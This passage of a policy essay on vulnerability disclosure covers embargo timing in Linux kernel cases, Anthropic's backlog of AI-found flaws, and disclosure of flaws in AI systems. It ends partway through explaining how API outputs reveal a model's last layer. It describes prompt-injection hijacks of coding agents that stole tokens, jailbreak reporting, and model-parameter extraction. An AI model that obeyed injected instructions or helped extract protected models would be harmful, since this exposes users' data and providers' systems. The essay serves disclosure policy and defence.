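Project Zero held back Meltdown past its 90-day deadline, one of five exceptions it made, and the decision is easy to defend. If it had published on day 90, hardly anyone would have been protected. Some people were unprepared even after seven months. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard of the flaw only in late December, and those of OpenBSD, a related system, learned of it from the news. Intel had to withdraw some of its first updates because they made computers restart.

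But a long embargo gives other people time to find the flaw. Two other teams found Meltdown independently, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre, all within about a year, although processors had worked this way for about two decades. Under the formula from the worked example, a 216-day wait exposes users for an average of about 14 days if rediscovery is slow and about 111 days if it is fast.

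If the fix still took 216 days, publishing on day 90 would be worse whether rediscovery was slow or fast, because every attacker could use the flaw for the remaining 126 days. Early publication would be better only if a workaround let enough users protect themselves as soon as they heard, about 91% of them with slow rediscovery or 32% with fast. Keeping a flaw secret for seven months was reasonable in 2017, but it would be much harder to justify for one that AI models can find.

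A flaw in a protocol, the shared rules by which computers communicate, is slow to fix because every program that follows the rules may have it. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a way to forge answers from the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. The main vendors released their fixes together on 8 July. The fixes made all forged answers harder to pass off, so comparing the old code with the new did not show exactly what Kaminsky had found. He planned to withhold the details until a conference in August, but on 21 July the security researcher Halvar Flake publicly guessed the flaw, and a security company that knew the details accidentally confirmed it. Users still had 13 days to install the fix before the details became public, because the fix itself had not revealed them.

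Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor, instead of applying its 30- or 45-day period, when software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or when fixing a flaw requires changing a specification. Owners of such equipment may be unable to install a fix the day it comes out. In the comments on *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), a reader who has developed medical equipment recalled waiting up to a year for a laboratory to test a product for approval.

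In an article that Schneier's post introduces, the policy expert Melissa Hathaway warns of the growing risk from old systems that nobody supports any more. Flaws in these systems will never be fixed, so the finder should warn owners directly where possible and publish enough for the rest to disconnect or replace the equipment. Technical details would add little to that warning, and attackers could use them for as long as the equipment stays in service.

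### Why embargoes with many parties leak

Suppose each party to an embargo independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret. The chance that at least one of n parties leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten parties, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. The 1% is only an illustration. A company that briefs hundreds of engineers is a bigger risk than a project with two maintainers, and nobody has good figures for either.

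The risk of a leak also grows with how long each party has to keep quiet. If the 1% applies to a 90-day embargo, a finder can reduce the total risk by telling most parties late. Telling three parties at the start and the other 47 only for the last 14 days lowers the chance of a leak from 39% to about 10%, but those 47 then have two weeks to prepare instead of three months.

Most people get Linux from a distribution, an organisation such as Debian or Red Hat that packages it with other software. Someone who finds a security flaw can warn the distributions privately through a mailing list called linux-distros, which allows an embargo of at most 14 days. Openwall, the project that hosts the list, recorded three embargoes from early 2026 that lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days, so the distributions seem to need nearly all the time they get.

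### Copy Fail

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), became public in 2026 before any distribution was ready, although its finders had waited for a fix. Anyone with an ordinary account on a machine could use it to take full control. CERT/CC explains that the attacker could write four chosen bytes into the computer's working copy of any file the account could read. Nearly every distribution released since 2017 had the flaw.

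Theori, a security company that was promoting an AI tool called Xint, reported the Linux kernel flaw Copy Fail to the kernel's security team on 23 March. Developers added a fix to the main kernel on 1 April, and Theori published on 29 April, according to the dates UCLA (2026) gave its staff and students. This was patient by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. But four weeks after the fix, CERT-EU warned in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) that no distribution had yet shipped a fixed kernel. By 30 April, UCLA was passing on reports of attacks.

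The distributions had not known that this fix was urgent. James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, quoted Brian Pak of Xint, who said the finders had given the security team a fully working exploit and had since learned that "such details don't automatically get forwarded downstream".

The security team never meant to forward them. In the same discussion, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) wrote that the team's role ends once a fix is in the main kernel. Its members are volunteers who get bugs fixed and coordinate nothing else. Whoever reported the flaw may tell the distributions, but Kroah-Hartman would prefer that they didn't, because he thinks contacting linux-distros causes more problems than it solves.

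Greg Kroah-Hartman pointed out that the kernel developers had published a severity score for Copy Fail, which they do for few flaws. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Openwall founder Solar Designer (2026) checked whether a distribution could have used this as a signal. The developers had scored 168 flaws on the same day, and Copy Fail's 7.8 out of 10 was within the 7.1 to 9.8 range of the others. He asked the security team to give distributions about a week's private notice of the few flaws that it knows will attract attention. Kroah-Hartman refused because the team has an understanding with lawyers and government agencies that it warns nobody early, and after one exception it would have to tell everyone about everything.

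Finders can warn the distributions themselves, but the two groups' rules make this awkward. The security company Qualys had found the linux-distros list useful because its members tested patches and prepared their updates in advance. But in March, Qualys announced that it would stop contacting the list about kernel flaws because coordinating with both groups had become too difficult.

Kroah-Hartman thinks distributions should follow the kernel's stable releases instead of picking out the fixes that look important. They would then not have to recognise one urgent fix among hundreds. But a finder has to plan for how distributions work now, and the state of their kernels on 29 April suggests that few would have been ready. Two weeks' private notice to linux-distros would probably have protected more users than four weeks in which the fix was public but nobody explained why it mattered.

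### An embargo that lasted less than a day

On 29 and 30 April Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two related kernel flaws, together called Dirty Frag, that also gave full control to anyone with an ordinary account. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) recounts that he sent patches to the kernel networking developers' public mailing list. On 7 May he gave linux-distros the details and his exploit, under an embargo due to end on 12 May. A forum thread, *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, quotes his condition that he would publish too if a third party published the exploit first.

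Somebody did so that same day. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) explained that he had built a public exploit from the fix, already in a public code repository, for one of the flaws. The security developer Brad Spengler had already said publicly that the change looked like a fix for the same kind of flaw as Copy Fail. SiCk had not spoken to anyone under the embargo and did not know about it, and he apologised to Kim.

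Kim then published everything with the distributions' agreement, although one of the two flaws still had no patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* described the distributions hurrying to prepare fixes. James saw the episode as a sign of how quickly people now turn a fix into an exploit.

The order of events made SiCk's exploit possible. The number of parties made no difference, because nobody on linux-distros had to leak anything. Under the list's instructions, people who find kernel flaws should wait for the fix before they contact the distributions. By then the best clue to the flaw may already be public, and the distributions are only starting work. Linux developers had similarly given Meltdown away by preparing the defence in the open. The people who have to distribute an open-source fix therefore need to hear of it before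 it becomes public.

Hurried fixes can introduce new flaws. Kim believed the fix of 5 May had accidentally opened a third flaw, the subject of a discussion that Schaumann replied to in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026). If Kim was right, the flaw existed for about nine days.

Some developers try to make their fixes harder to recognise. Willy Tarreau, who had predicted the death of embargoes, wrote in April that he removes unneeded details from the descriptions of his changes. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Yves-Alexis Perez objects that distributions and users then miss security fixes too. Perez has the better argument when the code is public, because a distribution has far more programs to watch than an attacker does.

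### What a coordinator does

When many vendors' products share a flaw, the finder can report it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC instead of locating and persuading each vendor. The coordinator finds out which products contain the flaw, brings their vendors into one discussion and gets them to agree on a disclosure date. It can also reduce the risk of a leak by deciding which vendors need to know early and which can wait, though it cannot make them better at keeping secrets.

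A coordinating body that is told about a flaw early can prepare advice for the public before the flaw is disclosed. CERT/CC learned of Meltdown and Spectre only when the public did. In its first note, it advised users to replace their processors, but it soon changed the advice to installing updates.

A coordinator would have been useful for Copy Fail, because the kernel team thought it was up to the finders to warn the distributions, while the finders thought the kernel team's process would take care of it.

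### More reports than maintainers can handle

Other fixes are slow only because the maintainers have so many to make. Anthropic publishes the most detailed public figures on this. Its models search open-source software for flaws, and outside security firms check some of the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
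| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reports went to 680 projects, but only 1,862 of the reports had passed an outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. It has not yet reported many other confirmed flaws, for lack of capacity.

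The backlog of unreported candidate vulnerabilities is growing. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted that 1,596 of 23,019 candidates had reached maintainers in roughly 60 days, and estimated that reporting the whole list would take about 2.4 years at that pace. By November there were 14,947 more candidates but only 3,491 more reports, or about four new candidates for each new report.

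Maintainers are struggling even with the reports they already receive. In July, *Policy Pulse* quoted Anthropic as saying that several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports, though this doesn't apply to flaws under active attack.

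Suppose a project can fix two flaws a week and a finder has 45 to report. If the finder sends them all at once with a 30-day deadline, the project will fix about eight in time, and the finder will publish the other 37 without a fix. If the finder sends two a week, the project can meet every deadline, but it will not hear of the last flaw for about five months. Pacing the reports prevents publication before a fix, but the last fix arrives at about the same time either way, so attackers have just as long to find that flaw first. Pacing also means the finder, not the maintainer, chooses which flaws come first, so the finder has to rank them well.

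Claude, Anthropic's model, has not always rated the severity of flaws well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The delay did no harm in those cases, but an attacker could have found the flaws first.

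Some maintainers share Valsorda's doubts about embargoes for flaws that AI finds. On the public security list, Jeremy Stanley wrote in April that he was tempted to stop handling such reports under embargo. Dahlman (2026) replied that the decision depends on how hard the flaw was to find. A flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is hardly secret, he argued, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find may be. He added that dropping embargoes would not reduce maintainers' work, because they would have to interrupt other tasks for each public flaw and would fix fewer flaws.

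Duplicated work is easier to reduce. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse where open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure are to divide up the scanning so they don't repeat each other's searches, check findings, and decide which patches to distribute first. This is a coordinator's job on a larger scale, and it may help maintainers more than any change to disclosure deadlines.

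### Proving what was known without revealing it

When a finder holds thousands of unpublished flaws, the public has to take a lot on trust. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem with a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a document about the flaw. The same document always gives the same hash, and even a slight change to it gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash.

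According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document for each flaw includes the project, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the document's hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds its status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw and releases the document. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and check that it matches the earlier entry.

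A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact description by the time it published the hash. This could settle an argument with another finder about who was first, or with a maintainer about what Anthropic knew. It is weaker evidence for the date in the entry, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, sometimes months apart. The ledger also can't show what Anthropic has left out, and its 7,349 entries are less than a fifth of the candidates.

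### VulnCheck's review and the overdue findings

The ledger let critics check whether Anthropic was meeting its 90-day deadline for publication. In June, Garrity found ten unpublished entries past the deadline and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. He called those 30 days the real test of the policy. Anthropic did not update the ledger again until late August.

By 9 November his verdict was harsher. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted just 217 findings marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. The number marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 over the same two months. He took this to confirm his earlier warning that other people would find the flaws while Anthropic held them back.

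Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that part of it holds and part rests on a misreading. The increase in duplicates was clearly misread. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw, so the increase is not evidence that others rediscovered the flaws. It does show careless reporting, because Anthropic admits that it had already reported many of the duplicates. The count of fixes is also misleading. Garrity himself noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. By November the dashboard listed 629, a rise of 208, not 15.

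His complaint about overdue findings is still valid, and Anthropic conceded the point a week after his review. If any of the ten findings from June are still secret when Anthropic begins publishing the backlog in January 2027, the maintainers will have had them for almost ten months.

Publishing a backlog of findings is riskier than publishing each one at its deadline. In November, 4,458 of the reported findings had no known patch. If even a tenth of those are serious and overdue, hundreds of unfixed flaws could become public within a few weeks, and some maintainers would face several at once. Anthropic could limit the damage by releasing workarounds first and spreading the technical details over a longer period.

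### Deadlines and unpaid work

Volunteers were objecting to deadlines before AI reports arrived in such numbers. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, a library for reading structured documents that Apple, Google and Microsoft all use in their products. In June 2025 he announced that he would no longer accept embargoes. He was spending several unpaid hours a week on security reports, so he decided to treat them like any other bug reports, making them public at once and fixing the bugs when he had time. Later that year he stepped down as maintainer.

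In autumn 2025, the developers of FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, had a similar dispute with Google. Google's AI tool Big Sleep had reported a flaw in FFmpeg's code for a video format from a 1995 computer game. The developers fixed it, but complained that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code and leaving the volunteers to repair them against a deadline. They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

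A flaw in an obscure format can still be dangerous, because an attacker can send a file in that format to someone who has never heard of the game. The flaw also exists whether or not anyone reports it. Google therefore has good reason to report what it finds, but that doesn't explain why a volunteer should do the repair for free. Unlike a commercial vendor, a volunteer who misses a deadline isn't letting down paying customers, and may respond to the pressure by leaving, as Wellnhofer did.

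The most common answer is to attach a fix to the report. Anthropic labels its suggested patches as AI-generated and offers to help finish them. The maintainer still has to understand and test each patch, then look after the code for years. Dahlman warned in April that even in simple tests, models wrote code that was both correct and secure only about half the time.

Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription, which may save them time but doesn't pay them for their work. In October it added free security scans, described in its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects have to ask for the scans, and their maintainers sort through the results themselves.

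Sorting the reports can take a lot of work. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Stenberg received 45 reports about curl from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Garrity thinks this casts doubt on the 94.2% rate at which outside firms confirm findings. But that rate covers only findings the firms reviewed, while the scanner sends results that no person has checked. The curl figures do show how much checking falls to the maintainer when the finder skips it.

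Anthropic's new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed. This is fair to maintainers, since nobody yet knows which findings are real, but a real flaw in an unread report could stay secret indefinitely. Starting the deadline when the maintainer confirms the flaw would solve part of the problem, but the deadline would never start if the maintainer never reviewed the report. The finder would still need to set a later date on which to check the report itself or pass it to a coordinator.

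## Flaws in AI systems

Even an overworked maintainer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software eventually. Some flaws in AI systems may be impossible to fix, because they come from behaviour the model learned in training rather than from a single line of code. A finder therefore needs to know which part of the system is at fault before deciding how long to delay publication.

### Which flaws a provider can fix

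A chatbot or AI agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, which passes text to the model, carries out the commands it produces and stores users' data. Bugs in this software are much like bugs in any other software. When the software runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can fix a bug for everyone at once, so there is no delay between the release of a fix and its installation.

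Learned behaviour is harder to correct than hand-written code because it depends on billions of numbers, the model's parameters, which developers adjust through training. If a model gives a patient bad advice, nobody can find the faulty number and change it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists the possible remedies as retraining the model, changing its design or redefining what it is for. A corrected problem can also return in the next version. Researchers keep finding ways around models' safeguards, and a provider that blocks one can't be sure there are no others.

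It can also be hard to tell whether a mistake is a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so Cattell and colleagues see little use in reporting one missed email, but they would value a report of an easy method that reliably defeats the filter.

Providers can often limit the damage from a weakness they cannot remove. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. A chatbot that can only write replies may do little harm this way, but an agent with access to someone's email can do a lot. The provider can restrict what the agent can access or require the user's approval before it acts, and both are changes to ordinary software.

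The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, has much less control. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall existing copies or make anyone switch. Companies that host the model can add their own filters, but these don't restrict an attacker running a private copy, who can also search it for more flaws without the developer noticing.

| Where the flaw is | Who can act | How complete the repair is | Who remains at risk |
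|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the provider's servers | The provider | Usually complete | People whose data attackers already took |
| Software that users install | The provider, then each user | Usually complete | Users of old versions |
| Learned behaviour of a hosted model | The provider | Partial | All users, but less than before |
| Learned behaviour of an open-weight model | Whoever runs a copy | Partial | Users of unchanged copies, and anyone attacked with one |

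### A bug in OpenAI's coding agent

Phantom Labs, the research team at the security company BeyondTrust, found an easily fixable bug in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works on projects stored on GitHub, a website where programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches. Codex used branch names in commands without checking them properly, so an attacker could put their own command in a branch name. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) explains that special characters resembling ordinary spaces could hide this command. The attacker could then steal the user's GitHub token, a digital key to the user's code. The web program phf had essentially the same flaw thirty years earlier.

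SC Media says Phantom Labs reported the bug on 16 December 2025 through the bounty platform Bugcrowd. According to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*, OpenAI released a first fix on 23 December, had added stronger protections by 30 January 2026, and gave the bug its highest priority rating on 5 February. The findings were public by 1 April, when ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, issued its notice.

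The first fix took a week and the full repair about 45 days, but the public heard only after about 15 weeks. Under a strict 30-day deadline, the details would have appeared on 15 January, about three weeks after the first fix and two weeks before the stronger protections. Secrecy did little for users after 30 January, because OpenAI had repaired the service by then. But anyone whose token had been stolen would have wanted to know in January, because fixing the server does not cancel the token.

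Providers can sometimes use the same kind of repair when the attack begins with a prompt. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT that let a single malicious prompt turn a conversation into a hidden channel for leaking messages and uploaded files. The channel ran through the Linux system that ChatGPT used, so OpenAI could close it without making the model immune to malicious prompts. OpenAI closed the channel on 20 February 2026, and the finders published in March. There was no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

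Microsoft patched a comparable flaw in its Copilot assistant in August 2026. A specially made link could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt and send out the user's data. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), the security company Varonis found the flaw by questioning Copilot. If questioning the product was enough, others could probably have found it too.

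AI products have a patch gap when users run part of the product themselves. The security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that programmers had connected to their GitHub projects, and stole access keys in each case. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum. None of the companies published a warning or gave the flaw a public identifier, so people using older versions had no way of knowing they should update. Vendors should publish a notice when they fix this kind of flaw, as they would for any other installed software.

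### What vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell substantial AI products. They found that 36% had no disclosure policy or other public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the companies that build the models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws. Data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68% offering no channel.

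The table shows how often the policies placed selected types of flaw in or out of scope. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from, jailbreaking is getting a model to break its safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
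| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern is clear. Vendors want reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule or, as with model extraction, threaten their own property. They are much less interested in reports about the content of a model's output.

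Vendors rarely said they excluded a flaw because it was hard to fix. Eight said that such reports showed too little impact, seven said that the behaviour was expected, and only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch it. Google also wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. But the user may intend to use the answer to harm people outside the session.

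Researchers may still be able to report a flaw that is out of scope for a reward. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed reports of AI flaws to a separate form or address. Others accept such reports without having said they would. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has patched prompt-injection flaws although its policy didn't mention AI.

Vendors' reporting policies poorly match the harms on public record. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such content. The incident data come mostly from news coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of visible harms like these and misses flaws that vendors quietly fixed.

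The study's data end in August 2025, and some of the same limits remained in 2026. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give an email address for reporting them. The company has run a separate programme for jailbreaks that work across many topics. AI is producing so many reports of ordinary bugs that bounty programmes have little room to widen their scope. In one week of 2026, Microsoft announced a record $20 million in yearly payments and Apple limited how many reports a researcher could file, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*.

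The May rules also ask finders not to tell anyone else about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. The company says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets itself no deadline. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it will soon give them 30 or 45 days. A company with its own servers and paid engineers can usually fix a bug faster than a volunteer, so it is hard to see why Anthropic should have longer.

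### Why telling one vendor is not enough

Guan's attack worked on three companies' agents. Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. Developers train their models in similar ways, and many products use the same few models.

Suppose a flaw affects four providers and the finder tells only one, which fixes it in ten days. The fix doesn't protect the other providers' users, because each company has to change its own system. If the finder then publishes, the other three providers learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers, and their users are no better off than under full disclosure. If the finder stays silent, those users remain exposed until someone else tells their providers.

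The first provider could warn the others, but has little commercial reason to help its competitors. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to every affected company. Anthropic's undated statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which AI companies would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them, but doesn't name the other companies or report any results.

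A finder may not know whom to tell about a flaw in an AI application. The flaw may lie in another company's model, and the application's maker may not say which model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward reports to their supplier or tell finders which model they use. Notifying more companies also increases the risk of a leak, as in any embargo with many parties.

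### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses what counts as a flaw. The vendor first publishes an extended model card, a document stating what the system is for and where its limits are, with measurable promises where possible. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise that it will raise a false alarm on no more than one harmless file in 1,000. A finder then submits inputs and outputs that appear to show a broken promise. The vendor checks whether the examples support the report and whether the behaviour violates the card.

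If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the finder, which would matter when they disagree about whether a few bad examples are typical. The vendor would keep the examples from accepted reports and test later versions of the system on them, in case the flaw comes back.

The weak point is that the vendor writes the card. The vendor may leave out known problems that it has no plan or ability to solve within a year, and if it promises little, it will have few flaws to answer for. To prevent this, the card would have to cover any use that becomes common, even if the vendor never intended it. Nearly 500 people tried a version of the process on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The institute's own staff judged the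 reports, so the trial did not test the independent panel.

The 2025 proposal by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors focuses more on getting reports to the right people. It adds a standard report form, legal wording to protect researchers, and rewards for reporting flaws other than security flaws. When reporting a flaw in a model's output, researchers would state on the form how often the bad output appears, so that the recipient can tell a pattern from a rare mistake. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company, much as CERT/CC does for software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how this could work through subscriptions, with Meta receiving every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency receiving every report tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

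*FLARE-AI* turns part of this plan into working software. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three let finders stay anonymous. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had gone public or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

The FLARE-AI form has six required fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for a researcher, so the form sends those cases to the proper authorities and does not accept the evidence. For other flaws, it produces a machine-readable report that the finder can send to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases at once. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default, which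 avoids creating a list of unfixed flaws that could tempt attackers, a concern critics raised about the European reporting law.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system, and several organisations have committed to connecting to it. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, but there are no figures yet on how many people use it or whether it speeds up repairs. The system only delivers reports, so four companies that receive the same one still have to agree on a publication date themselves.

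### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test AI systems without permission may face a lawsuit, prosecution or the loss of their accounts. Companies' terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which testing may require. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models that other products rely on, offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

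Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main American computer-crime law. It is less clear whether the policy covers testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice, which involves no break-in. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026).

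In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue, to waive some terms of service and to support researchers whom others sue over authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so it doesn't fully protect someone who tests the same flaw on several providers' models. According to HackerOne's guidance, it also doesn't oblige a company to accept more types of flaw.

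Companies can also make their own promises of legal protection, known as safe harbours. Among the AI vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found that 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action against finders who follow its rules, but it alone decides whether they have, and one rule is to wait for its permission before publishing. A finder who publishes without permission therefore risks losing the protection.

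*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from disclose.io, examined ten US state bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the bills penalises researchers, but none protects those who use an advanced model for authorised security work. Most would require large developers to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and disclose.io expects this to give developers another reason to refuse legitimate requests that look suspicious. Connecticut's law comes closest to protecting researchers because its definition of a cyberattack covers only unauthorised access, but a developer can still treat an authorised test as misuse.

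### Whether to publish a flaw that cannot be fixed

If a flaw in a model can't be fixed, waiting for a fix only keeps users uninformed. But attackers can use published details for as long as the model is in service, as they can with equipment that nobody supports any more.

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, distinguishes two kinds of flaw in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. A flaw is a security vulnerability if it is widely agreed to be undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days. Most other unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, deception or harmful responses about mental health, counts as a behavioural flaw. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing,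 based partly on whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in time and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

The case for publishing is strongest when a flaw does harm without an attacker. If a chatbot encourages a lonely user's delusions, for example, publishing that finding teaches attackers little, while users and parents who learn of it can choose another product. Even a short delay then needs a justification, such as a repair that the developer has nearly finished.

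Publishing a flaw is much harder to defend when the user is the attacker and the victims are other people. If a model can be made to help with a biological weapon, the victims cannot protect themselves by switching to another chatbot. Transluce may withhold details of how to exploit such a flaw, particularly in open-weight models, where no patch can reach every copy. Developers and hosting companies still need to know about the flaw, because they can add filters to the copies they run. The public can learn that the risk exists without learning how to exploit it.

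Prompt injection is a more difficult case because publication helps both attackers and users. An attacker can copy a working example, but a user who knows of the danger can disconnect an agent from their email or stop it acting without approval. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (August 2025) describes a series of flaws in AI tools that the researcher Johann Rehberger had published. Many vendors had not fixed them after 90 or 120 days. Those vendors could at least have limited what their tools could do, and there was little reason to expect them to act if Rehberger stayed silent longer. By then, users of these tools needed a warning, though it would have worked without a ready-made attack.

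*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, makes its methods, edited prompts and summary results public, while reviewers and affected providers can receive the full transcripts. But only the restricted material identifies which results belong to which provider. That may spare a company embarrassment, but it keeps users from learning what they most need to know, which is whether their own product has the flaw.

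Another reason to hold back some examples is that a developer can train a model to handle every published prompt correctly without changing the underlying behaviour. Transluce may therefore keep some of its test prompts private and use them later to check whether the developer has fixed the flaw itself.

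## Extracting model parameters and training data through an interface

Some flaws in AI systems reveal what the provider meant to keep secret, such as the model's parameters or the text it was trained on. Providers of closed models sell access through an API, which lets other programs send text to the model and receive its answers. Every answer depends on the secret parameters, so someone who collects enough answers can sometimes infer information about those parameters. Researchers have recovered part of a commercial model this way and have made other models output their training data. Rival companies have used the same kind of access, on a much larger scale, to copy a model's capabilities.

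### How answers reveal a model's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models using only the models' outputs. Their method relies on how a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each choice, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It computes these scores from a hidden vector, a much shorter list of numbers that represents the text so far. The last layer is a table of parameters, W, with a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden vector g. Multiplying the two gives the list of scores z:

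z = W·g

If the hidden vector had one number and the vocabulary had three tokens, every list of scores would be a multiple of the same three numbers. Anyone who saw a few lists would notice this and realise that a single hidden number determined each list.

The same thing happens in a full-size model. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the hidden vector has 2,048 numbers. Each answer is a list of 100,000 scores, but the model can only produce lists that mix the 2,048 columns of W in different proportions. Someone who has 2,048 sufficiently varied answers can reproduce any later answer by mixing those. The number of independent lists in a collection is its rank, so the rank of 3,000 answers would still be 2,048, which reveals the length of the hidden vector, known as the model's hidden size.

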